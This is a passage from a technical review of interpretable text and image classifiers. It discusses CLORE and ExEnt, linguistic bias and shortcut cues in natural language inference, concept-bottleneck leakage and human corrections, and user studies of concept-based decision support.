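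CONDA has no correct labels for the new pictures, so it takes provisional ones from the two opaque classifiers, using whichever is more confident about each picture. This largely explains why the repaired bottlenecks end up close to the accuracy of the better opaque classifier on most of the datasets. It also explains why the repair did harm in three cases. The bottleneck that learned its own concepts was already more accurate than both opaque classifiers on the two noisy datasets and on the tissue images, and learning from their labels lowered its accuracy by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. Before the repair, it was also the most accurate of the three bottlenecks on every dataset except Waterbirds, although nobody had chosen or named its concepts in advance.

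## Changing the wording without changing the answer

A classifier that reads text can also make mistakes because of how the text is phrased. A mushroom with a pungent odour is just as poisonous if the note recording the odour is wordy or ends with a question mark. If such details change the classifier's answer, it has a linguistic bias.

### CLORE's test

Han and colleagues tested CLORE and ExEnt for linguistic bias on the table tasks from *CLUES*. They automatically made one of three changes to the text of the table rows:

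- They added punctuation such as "?" and "...", which can make a statement sound doubtful.
- They replaced the vertical bar used as a joining character with phrases such as "is claimed to be", so that an entry presumably read "odor is claimed to be pungent".
- They appended a wordy sentence of about 30 words.

ExEnt's accuracy reportedly dropped by a large amount, while CLORE's did not change significantly. The exact sizes of the changes are hard to determine because the bar chart of the results has no printed values. Its axis runs from 40% to 60%, and ExEnt normally scored 54.8%, so if all the bars fit on the chart, ExEnt lost at most about 15 points. Starting the axis at 40% also exaggerates the differences, since a 5-point loss would shorten ExEnt's bar by about a third.

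The error bars show a standard deviation, but Han and colleagues don't specify what varied. It was most likely the choice of phrase or punctuation mark. It can't have been the training run, because they used a single random seed throughout, and it probably wasn't the task, because accuracies on tables with five rows vary far too much to fit on that axis. If so, the bars don't show whether the result would hold after retraining.

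Two of the changes also arguably alter the meaning. ExEnt began as a model of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The odour is pungent" does not follow from "the odour is claimed to be pungent", and a question doesn't assert anything. Part of ExEnt's drop may come from a distinction it learned in its earlier training. The appended sentence is the fairest of the three tests, provided it was unrelated to the task.

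### Why CLORE might be steadier

CLORE's matching method is a plausible explanation, although Han and colleagues did not test it. CLORE scores each attribute by its best match with any token in the input. If "pungent" matches the attribute "pungent odour" with a cosine of 0.8 and no word in the appended sentence scores above 0.3, the attribute's score stays at 0.8, whereas an average over all the words would fall sharply.

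CLORE encodes the explanation separately from the table row, so a change to the row also can't affect how it parses the explanation. ExEnt processes the two together, so an extra word in the row can affect how it interprets the explanation.

This protection is incomplete. The vector for "pungent" depends on its context, so 30 extra words may change it and weaken its match. They also add 30 chances of an accidental match, which would raise low scores more often than high ones and so narrow the gap between categories.

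The same matching rule creates a weakness. Suppose the appended words add vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, and leave the original vectors unchanged. The new score for an attribute w is then

max(old score, cos(y₁, w), cos(y₂, w), …),

which can't be lower than the old score. An appended sentence that names an attribute can therefore only raise that attribute's score. With no NOT in the templates and a positive certainty value, the category's score can't fall either.

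Suppose CLORE scores an edible mushroom that smells of almonds 0.7 for "edible" and 0.2 for "poisonous", and someone then adds the sentence "Mushrooms with a pungent odour also grow in this wood." If "pungent odour" matches the poisonous category's attribute at 0.9, and that category's rule has only one condition, CLORE will answer "poisonous". If the rule required three attributes, the added sentence would have to supply all the missing ones. ExEnt could make the same mistake, but a network that processes the whole text could at least learn that the sentence is about other mushrooms. This weakness is also inferred from the formula, and the paper's three changes do not test for it.

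Han and colleagues credit CLORE's steadiness to its logical parsing and reasoning. If attribute matching is responsible, CLORE-plain should be just as steady, because it matches attributes in the same way. They did not include CLORE-plain in this test, so we can't tell from the result whether AND and OR contributed.

The experiment used ExEnt as the only comparison model and *CLUES* as the only benchmark. Han and colleagues introduce it by citing research on slanted news coverage, but it does not examine social bias, such as different treatment of men and women. It also measures accuracy, not whether individual answers changed. If a change in wording corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong, accuracy would stay the same.

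### Rewording the explanation

All three changes were to the input. Changes to the explanation would probably affect CLORE more, because it takes its attributes, template and certainty value from the explanation. For ExEnt, the accuracies that Wei and colleagues list for single explanations allow a rough test of such changes, since several pairs of explanations express nearly the same rule.

| Task | One wording | Accuracy (%) | Another wording | Accuracy (%) |
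|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver patients | "Patients over the age of forty are liver patients" | 42.6 | "Age group above 40 ensures liver patient" | 37.4 |
| Banknotes | "A fake banknote has a variance level over 4.0" | 46.2 | "Variance above 4 leads to the results of FAKE" | 43.3 |
| Contraceptive choice | If the wife's education is not high, the method is "no-use or short-term" | 27.5 | The same, but the method is "not long-term" | 23.4 |
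| Travel insurance | "Annual income above 1049999 indicates" that a person took insurance | 42.5 | The same, but with "indicate" | 37.4 |

The contraceptive task has only three labels, so its two explanations are logically equivalent. In the insurance task, one missing letter changed the number of correct answers by 20 out of 398. These differences are small compared with the 36 points between "Frequent flyer" and "Frequently flyer" in the same task, which shows that the effect of rewording is hard to predict. Better English didn't reliably help. Wei and colleagues found that ExEnt tended to be more accurate with explanations that had a higher perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned their wording a lower probability.

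They also gave the explanations to general language models in two formats. On the car task, one of these models, T0, was right 3.8% of the time when it received all the explanations in one prompt, and 71.7% of the time when it received them one at a time and the researchers took a majority vote. A classifier that always answered "unacceptable" would also score 71.7%, and quite different models also scored 3.8%. Changing the format probably just switched T0 from one constant answer to another.

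### Wording cues in natural language inference

Researchers have studied this kind of problem most closely in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails or contradicts another, the hypothesis. If it does neither, the pair is neutral. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences.

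A classifier can often find the right answer from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, which is based on photo captions, while always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of the more varied MNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always giving the most common answer would score about 35%.

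The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis that it entailed, one that contradicted it and one that was neutral. To contradict the premise quickly, many used words such as "nobody" or "never". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentence longer. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

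Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word signals a label with pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. If a third of all hypotheses were contradictions, but four fifths of the hypotheses containing "nobody" were, the PMI of "nobody" with contradiction would be ln(0.8 / 0.333), or about 0.88.

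They then split the test sets into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three networks that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may be due to pairs that are hard for other reasons, but its size suggests that the networks relied heavily on wording. Training only on hard pairs would not easily fix this. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a new cue that a pair is entailed or neutral.

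*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label hypotheses written by language models without being given the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may use some of the same phrasing.

Another cue is the word overlap between the two sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built around three shortcuts based on it. Each hypothesis below repeats words from its premise but does not follow from it.

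| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is … | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit the first shortcut and only 261 go against it. Even those 261 are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they could be, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a network can learn that as a separate cue.

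McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MNLI. All were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer, but when the shortcuts mislead, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest network, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with ordinary training still scored 52.4% on HANS overall and under 10% on each group of misleading pairs. The best method of reducing its reliance on shortcuts raised overall accuracy to 65.0%.

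### Logic in inference models

Explicit structure might help with such pairs, because grammar distinguishes the person who pays from the person who gets paid. One of the four networks in the HANS study, SPINN, received a parse tree of each sentence and used it to combine the words. It did best of the four on the second shortcut, probably because "the actor danced" is not a unit in the tree for "The doctor near the actor danced". BERT, which received no tree, did better than SPINN on the first and third shortcuts.

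*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) replaced the sentences with a more abstract structure, graphs of who did what to whom. Networks trained on these graphs were even more biased towards entailment than networks trained on text. The paper suggests that the graph-trained networks had learned to look for overlapping symbols instead of overlapping words. In these systems, the structure is part of the input and an opaque network still makes the decision.

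Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, let a fixed rule make the decision. Their system cuts the hypothesis into spans around its noun phrases. BERT compares each span, and some longer combinations of neighbouring spans, with the whole premise while the rest of the hypothesis is hidden. The system then applies a rule:

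- If any span contradicts the premise, the answer is contradiction.
- If no span contradicts it but at least one is neutral, the answer is neutral.
- Otherwise, the answer is entailment.

If the premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water and the hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard", that span alone makes the answer neutral. The premise therefore entails the hypothesis when it entails every span, and contradicts the hypothesis when it contradicts at least one.

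The training data has labels for whole sentences but not for spans, so the system learns from its highest span score. The training penalty for contradiction includes the term (max aᵢ − y)², where aᵢ is the contradiction score of span i, and y is 1 if the pair is a contradiction and 0 otherwise. This pushes at least one span's score up in contradictory pairs and every span's score down in the others.

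With all of SNLI for training, the rule lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.8% for ordinary BERT to 90.3% for the system. Three earlier logical systems had scored between 81.2% and 87.8%. Stacey and colleagues also trained the system and BERT on only 1,000 examples, either from SNLI or from SICK, a smaller collection of sentence pairs. The table gives percentage accuracies.

| Test set | BERT, trained on SNLI | Span rule, trained on SNLI | BERT, trained on SICK | Span rule, trained on SICK |
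|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 73.9 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| SNLI, hard pairs | 59.3 | 59.5 | 38.3 | 44.6 |
| MNLI, first test set | 48.5 | 54.8 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| MNLI, second test set | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| HANS | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.6 |

The rule clearly helped on text from new sources. When trained on SNLI, the system also learned from words that people had highlighted as important, and BERT did not get these highlights. But the gains on MNLI were similar when the system was trained on SICK, where there were no highlights.

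It did much less against wording cues. After training on SNLI, where the hypothesis-only cues are strong, it gained only 0.2 points on the hard pairs. On HANS it scored exactly 50%, the score a classifier would get by always answering "entailment". Every word of a HANS hypothesis is also in the premise, so each span can look supported. The rule then correctly derives entailment from wrong judgements about the spans. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that links between particular words and labels may still influence the decision about a span. For example, a classifier could label a span a contradiction just because it contains "nobody", as it could with a whole sentence.

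### Extracting facts before applying rules

A later system, described in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023), splits up the premise instead, using GPT-3 to turn it into a list of short facts. A smaller network, DeBERTa, compares each fact with the hypothesis. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the answer is contradiction. If none does but at least one entails it, the answer is entailment. Otherwise, the answer is neutral.

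They trained the system on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs, and compared it with DeBERTa alone, using two sizes of DeBERTa. The table shows percentage accuracies averaged over ten training runs. The last three test sets come from other sources.

| Test set | Smaller DeBERTa | Smaller, with facts and rules | Larger DeBERTa | Larger, with facts and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 58.5 | 60.7 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
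| ConTRoL | 53.7 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| RTE | 85.0 | 80.8 | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| WNLI | 59.6 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 77.0 |

Facts and rules improved the smaller network's accuracy on ANLI but not the larger one's. On data from new sources, they improved accuracy on one set and reduced it on two, for both networks. The gain on ANLI also depended on giving GPT-3 the hypothesis at test time and having it generate one more relevant fact. Without this fact, the smaller system scored 58.4%, no better than DeBERTa alone.

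The extra fact matters because the rule can't combine facts. For example, one hypothesis states that an album "hit number 23 in 1992". The original list gives the release date and the chart position as separate facts, and neither alone implies the hypothesis. The extra fact includes both. Even with these additions, Stacey and colleagues found that no single fact implied the hypothesis in 21 of 100 cases.

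These tests use new datasets, so they don't directly measure whether the system gives the same answer when someone rewords a premise. They do show that extraction is a separate source of error, since later rules can't restore anything GPT-3 leaves out of the list.

### Larger language models

Larger models have made much more progress on HANS than the span rule did. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave GPT-4o eight solved SNLI examples in its prompt, and it scored 88.1% on HANS without any explicit logic. The comparison with BERT isn't entirely fair, since HANS had been public for five years when GPT-4o was released in 2024 and may have been in its training data, but broad training can evidently overcome most of the overlap shortcut.

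Honda and Oka also had the model write a justification for every possible answer before choosing one. This raised its score on HANS slightly, to 88.9%, while a justification for a single answer lowered it to 86.4%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs. The effect was larger on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with very similar wording mean the same thing. Accuracy there rose from 65.2% to 70.9%, but it fell from 83.7% to 78.9% on QQP, the ordinary set of question pairs that supplied the solved examples for PAWS.

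A written principle can also help during training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI together with a statement of how to approach the task. Accuracy on HANS rose, mainly on the pairs where the shortcuts mislead, and the benefit did not depend on one particular wording of the principle. Training with the principle reduced a linguistic bias, but the models remained opaque and did not compose rules when classifying.

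A model with high average accuracy can still give inconsistent answers. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced one word at a time in both the premise and the hypothesis of SNLI and MNLI pairs. Replacing "girl" with another suitable noun in both sentences, for example, changes their content but should not change the relation between them. They made at least 20 variants of each pair and counted the pair as correct only if the model got a required share of them right.

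The tested models, which included Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, were about as accurate on individual variants as on the original pairs. Their scores fell considerably as the share of variants they had to get right rose, and replaced verbs were the hardest for them. If all 20 variants must be right, a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of pairs. If its errors always fell on the same pairs, it would pass on 90%. The measure therefore distinguishes a model that consistently fails on certain problems from one whose answers depend on the choice of words. Both language models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best models.

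Extracting facts first and then applying a fixed rule could make answers more consistent, because rewording the input could then change the label only by changing the facts. If a rule uses three facts and rewording changes each of them 2% of the time, the label can change at most 6% of the time. This would be an improvement on a model whose direct answers change 10% of the time, but possibly not on one whose answers change 3% of the time. Repeating Stein and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with and without a program, but with reworded questions, would show whether the program makes the answers more consistent.

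## What the readable rules are worth

A readable rule can be useful even if it doesn't make a classifier more accurate. People could use it to check the classifier's reasoning, predict its behaviour or correct its mistakes. But this only works if they understand the rule, the classifier uses it the way they understand it, and their corrections improve its answers.

### Reading CLORE's rules

To test whether CLORE picks out sensible attributes, Han and colleagues marked the key phrases in 100 of the 344 explanations by hand, then found the tokens to which CLORE had given the most attention. Of these tokens, 52% fell inside the marked phrase, 81% inside it or within five tokens of it, and 95% inside it or within ten.

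The last two figures mean little because the explanations are short. "Age group above 40 ensures liver patient" has only seven words, so almost any choice would be within five tokens of the key phrase. The 52% is also hard to judge because, when CLORE found several attributes, the researchers counted only the one closest to the marked phrase. If the phrase takes up a quarter of a sentence and a program picks three tokens at random, the chance that at least one falls inside is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. CLORE's choices don't look random, but without a random baseline the figure can't show how much better than chance they are.

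The rules that CLORE prints vary in quality. For a sentence about associations with "American" in their names, it prints association_has_'American', which is correct. For the league "W-PSL", it prints league_is_W, which would make a reader think the league is called "W".

For the explanation about cars "with higher safety and capacity", the printed rule is with_higher_safety ∧ and_capacity. In the sentence, "higher" applies to both nouns, but someone reading the rule would think any capacity will do. That reading could well be wrong, because the vector for "capacity" depends on its context and may include the sense of "higher". The evidence displayed with the rule doesn't show whether it is. It links the first attribute to columns one to three of the table and the second to columns two and three, so a reader can't tell which column counted for which attribute.

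The rule for liver patients, group_above_40 ∧ ensures_liver, is more misleading. The words "ensures liver" come from the part of the sentence that names the category and don't describe a property a patient can have, but a reader would conclude that CLORE checks the patient's age and some finding about the liver. CLORE gives these words a score, and if it is lower than the score for age, this meaningless match decides the result.

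CLORE's certainty values are no easier to interpret. They correlate only weakly with expert ratings (0.271), so a linear relation would explain only about 7% of the variation. In CLORE, "often" has a relatively high value and "likely" a lower one, whereas Ghosh and colleagues ranked "likely" above "often" when they trained LaSQuE.

The printed rule also leaves out most of the calculation. For three attributes joined by AND, a person needs only two comparisons to find the lowest score. CLORE scores all seven templates with ten comparisons, then averages them with seven multiplications and six additions. It then applies the certainty value and repeats the process for every explanation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the output of supposedly readable models, and to predict how it would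 change after a small change to the input. People became less accurate as the number of operations increased. Most people could probably follow CLORE's printed rule, but few could reproduce its score.

### Whether attention shows what matters

CLORE names its attributes after the words with the highest attention weights. Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a network's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights in several language tasks were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change to each word's vector would change the answer. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. If a network would give the same answer while attending to quite different words, the highlighted words are a doubtful explanation for that answer.

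Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to cover the whole model. They proposed four tests. The simplest gives every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, its learned weights can't explain much. The others measure how much the weights vary between training runs, test the weights in a simpler diagnostic model, and train a complete model to use misleading weights. They found misleading weights, but these performed poorly in the diagnostic model, so they concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention.

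Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates well with measured importance. They tested in experiments whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. Trust and reliance are different criteria from faithfulness, since people can also trust a false explanation.

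Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested faithfulness more directly by deleting words. Highlighted words are "sufficient" if the model keeps its answer when it sees only those words, and "comprehensive" if removing them greatly reduces its confidence. Plain attention sometimes did worse than randomly chosen words. In a model trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, attention scored 0.22 for comprehensiveness, while random words scored 0.27. Attention multiplied by its gradient beat random words on both measures in all 18 combinations of training and test data.

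These results don't show how faithful CLORE's attention is, but they suggest two simple checks. One is to replace its attention weights with equal ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the printed attribute names would have little connection to the answers. The other is to remove the highlighted words from the explanations and compare the effect with that of removing random words.

### What an attribute score contains

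An explicit trace is faithful only to the logical step, as Marra and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show what an attribute's detector responds to, even if the attribute is perfectly named. Raman and colleagues tested this by covering parts of birds in photographs with black patches. A good tail-colour detector's score should change a lot when the patch covers the tail and hardly at all when it covers something else. On average, covering the relevant part changed a detector's score by 0.113, and covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, hiding the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged.

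Raman and colleagues think the detectors infer a tail's colour from the head or body. This works as long as the colours go together. It would fail on a bird with a familiar body and an unfamiliar tail, though detecting attributes separately is supposed to handle such new combinations. More varied training helped. In a related test, researchers looked for images that shared an attribute but got very different scores for it, and these differences shrank when training included more combinations of attributes.

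A detector can respond to the right part of the image and still pass on more information than its name implies, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to label a person as male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is possible because a score can take many values. An attribute recorded only as yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. But if a detector gives "long tail" a score of 0.7 for sage thrashers and 1.0 for Bendire's thrashers, the final layer can use the difference to tell the two species apart, although both have long tails.

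Leakage can make a model look better than it should. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the other six points must come from something else. Defining leakage as this excess misses it in models that stay below the ceiling. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses two measures from information theory. One measures how much more information about the label each predicted concept carries than the true concept does. The other measures how much more information pairs of predicted concepts give about each other than the true pairs do.

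These measures also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the first measure for four kinds of concept model, each trained once. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two models that use a vector for each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores contain almost no hidden information, but they don't explain its answers.

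*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model may need some extra information to be accurate, and this can be benign if people can still correct the model. That argument is reasonable for someone who wants an accurate assistant, but less helpful to someone who needs the displayed concepts to be the whole reason for a decision, such as a patient contesting a diagnosis.

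### Correcting an attribute

Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives each photograph the score

2 × (yellow eyes) + 2 × (long tail) + (streaked breast) − 3.5

and answers "sage thrasher" if the result is above zero. A branch partly hides the bird's tail, so the detectors return 0.9 for the eyes, 0.2 for the tail and 0.8 for the breast. The total is −0.5 and the model answers no. A person who can see enough of the tail sets its score to 1. The total becomes 1.1 and the answer changes to yes. In CLORE, with the three attributes joined by AND, the same correction would raise the rule's score from 0.2 to 0.8.

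Leakage can turn a correct intervention into a harmful one. For example, the detector for long tails gives 0.7 to sage thrashers and 1.0 to Bendire's thrashers. A person looking at a sage thrasher sees a long tail and raises the 0.7 to 1, which may lead the model to change its answer from "sage thrasher" to "Bendire's thrasher". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that interventions can lower the accuracy of leaky models because they supply only the information people intended the concept to carry. The model loses the hidden information it had come to rely on.

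*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in models that keep hidden information after a correction. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. If a person marks the concept as present, the model uses only the first vector, but that vector still depends on the image, so the model can use information that is missing from its list of concepts. On CUB with a quarter of the usual 112 concepts, CEM identified 74.4% of the birds, compared with 56.5% for a plain bottleneck and 71.4% for an opaque network.

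This extra path causes problems when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random specks to the test pictures and then corrected the concepts. In a plain bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces every number that the final layer receives, so accuracy is the same on noisy and clean pictures. Even after every concept was corrected, CEM's vectors still carried the effects of the noise, and its accuracy stayed well below its level on clean pictures. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

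Designers therefore face a trade-off. A plain bottleneck responds reliably to corrections, but its accuracy is limited by its list of concepts. A model with a bypass can compensate for an incomplete list, but it may respond poorly to corrections when a shift in the data makes them most necessary. As a minimum standard, the researchers propose that after someone corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier given only those concepts.

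Their repair, MixCEM, tries to use the bypass only when it is safe. Each concept has a fixed vector c̄, which is the same for every image, and a residual r(x), which depends on the image x. The model combines them as

c = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) × r(x),

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty between 0 and 1. At p = 0.99 the entropy is 0.08, so the model uses 92% of the residual. At p = 0.9 it uses 53%, and at p = 0.5 it uses none. Concept predictions were less certain on noisy pictures, so the noise itself tends to close the bypass. Training also drops residuals at random and rewards the model for classifying correctly from the fixed vectors alone.

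MixCEM matched CEM on clean pictures from the reduced CUB task, at 74.5%, and responded much better to corrections on noisy ones. On noisy animal photographs, with only a tenth of the usual concepts available, it led CEM by up to about 48 points after corrections. It also did better under blurring and other changes. It was still fragile without corrections, and when specks covered 5% of the pixels, its accuracy on the reduced CUB task was only 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for CEM. The method would also fail to close the bypass if a network were confident about a shifted image, although the researchers adjust the probabilities after training to make overconfidence less likely. Corrections are also impossible when an image is too damaged for a person to read the concepts in it.

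CLORE should behave like a plain bottleneck in this respect, because only one number per attribute reaches its logical structure, and the template probabilities and certainty value come from the explanation. If someone corrected every attribute score, the photograph could no longer affect the result. This follows from CLORE's formulas, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people can sensibly correct attributes such as "ensures liver".

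### Whether people benefit

In the experiments on leakage poisoning, a program made the corrections using the dataset's labels, whereas people may overlook errors, introduce new ones or ignore the controls. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) recommends separating what a designer can change, such as the number of features and whether the model's workings are visible, from the effects on users. Users may get better at predicting the model's output, change how often they depart from its advice, or notice more of its errors. An improvement in one doesn't imply an improvement in the others.

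*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a concept bottleneck model as an adviser to 12 doctors with dermatology experience diagnosing skin conditions and 104 other people playing blackjack. The blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had adjusted its concepts and 77.1% of the others. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and the researchers saw signs of misplaced trust. Players who saw the concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the model's suggestion (p = 0.042), but this is weak evidence because each group had only about 13 people.

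The doctors showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's initial diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they adjusted a concept and 81.8% of the rest. The model was right 70% of the time, so Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts helped the doctors trust it to the right degree. An equally good explanation is that the doctors adjusted concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. In both studies, people's changes often improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's answers, probably because the model weighted the concepts differently than a person would.

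*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It analysed results from 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using fairly subjective concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of help from a model. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items. The table shows people's accuracy.

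| Help from the model | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

People who saw only the label did about as well as the model alone. Concepts added 2 to 4 points over the label alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Concepts did help when the model was wrong about emails. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

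About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy in that group rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). However, the exclusion may have removed less motivated people from one group and not the other. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The p-value is so close to the threshold that the result needs repeating.

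People were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the sparrow study they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and for emails the figures were 22% and 9%. They therefore left most of the model's mistakes unchanged. People were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, but changing concepts made no significant difference to accuracy for emails. Clear, visible attributes seem to matter here, though the two tasks also differed in familiarity.

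Overall trust in the model was about the same with and without readable concepts. In both studies, people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group on one of the eight questions, which asked whether the system could outperform a novice. They may have lost some confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, which would be a sign that the display was working.

### What explanations cost in accuracy

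Some text classifiers first select a few words as evidence, then base their answer on those words alone. The selected words are therefore faithful evidence for the second step, but nothing shows why the first step chose them. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such systems on film, restaurant and product reviews. They trained each on one source, tested it on two others, and compared it with a similar network that read the full text.

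HardKuma, which learns to select words and classify text together, did not perform significantly differently from its full-text counterpart in 9 of 12 tests on new sources. For FRESH, which selects words using another model's importance scores, the same was true in only 5 of 12. The comparison favours HardKuma because its counterpart was an LSTM, an older and weaker type of network, while FRESH was compared with BERT. The table shows average F1 scores, with FRESH using the best way of scoring words, attention multiplied by its gradient.

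| System | Same source: full text | Same source: selected words | New source: full text | New source: selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | 78.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| FRESH | 81.7 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

HardKuma lost between 2 and 3 points whether or not the source was new, so selecting evidence did not change its robustness. FRESH lost more on new sources, largely because its score fell from 86.8 to 59.3 in one case, but it was still more accurate than HardKuma in 11 of the 12 tests. When trained and tested on long film reviews, HardKuma kept only 1.9% of the words and scored 82.0, compared with 87.4 for the full text.

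Asking a general model to explain its answers can also make them less accurate. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed four models a few labelled pictures and asked them to label a new one, either with no explanation or with one of four kinds. These ranged from ordinary sentences to definitions in description logic, a formal language for stating what belongs to a category. Average accuracy fell at each step, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal definitions.

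Most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the models whose total size is public, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than one point on average, and Llama 4 Scout gained slightly. On photographs of textures, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.1% when it had to write formal definitions. Explaining in ordinary sentences barely lowered accuracy on average, so the formal notation seems to be a bigger problem than having to explain.

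The formal definitions were also worse explanations. A separate language model rated their logical coherence at 2.97 out of 5, compared with 4.84 for ordinary sentences, and judged that they left out more of what was visible in the picture. The definitions looked like checkable rules, but no program applied them to produce the label, whereas CLORE's logical structure does produce it.
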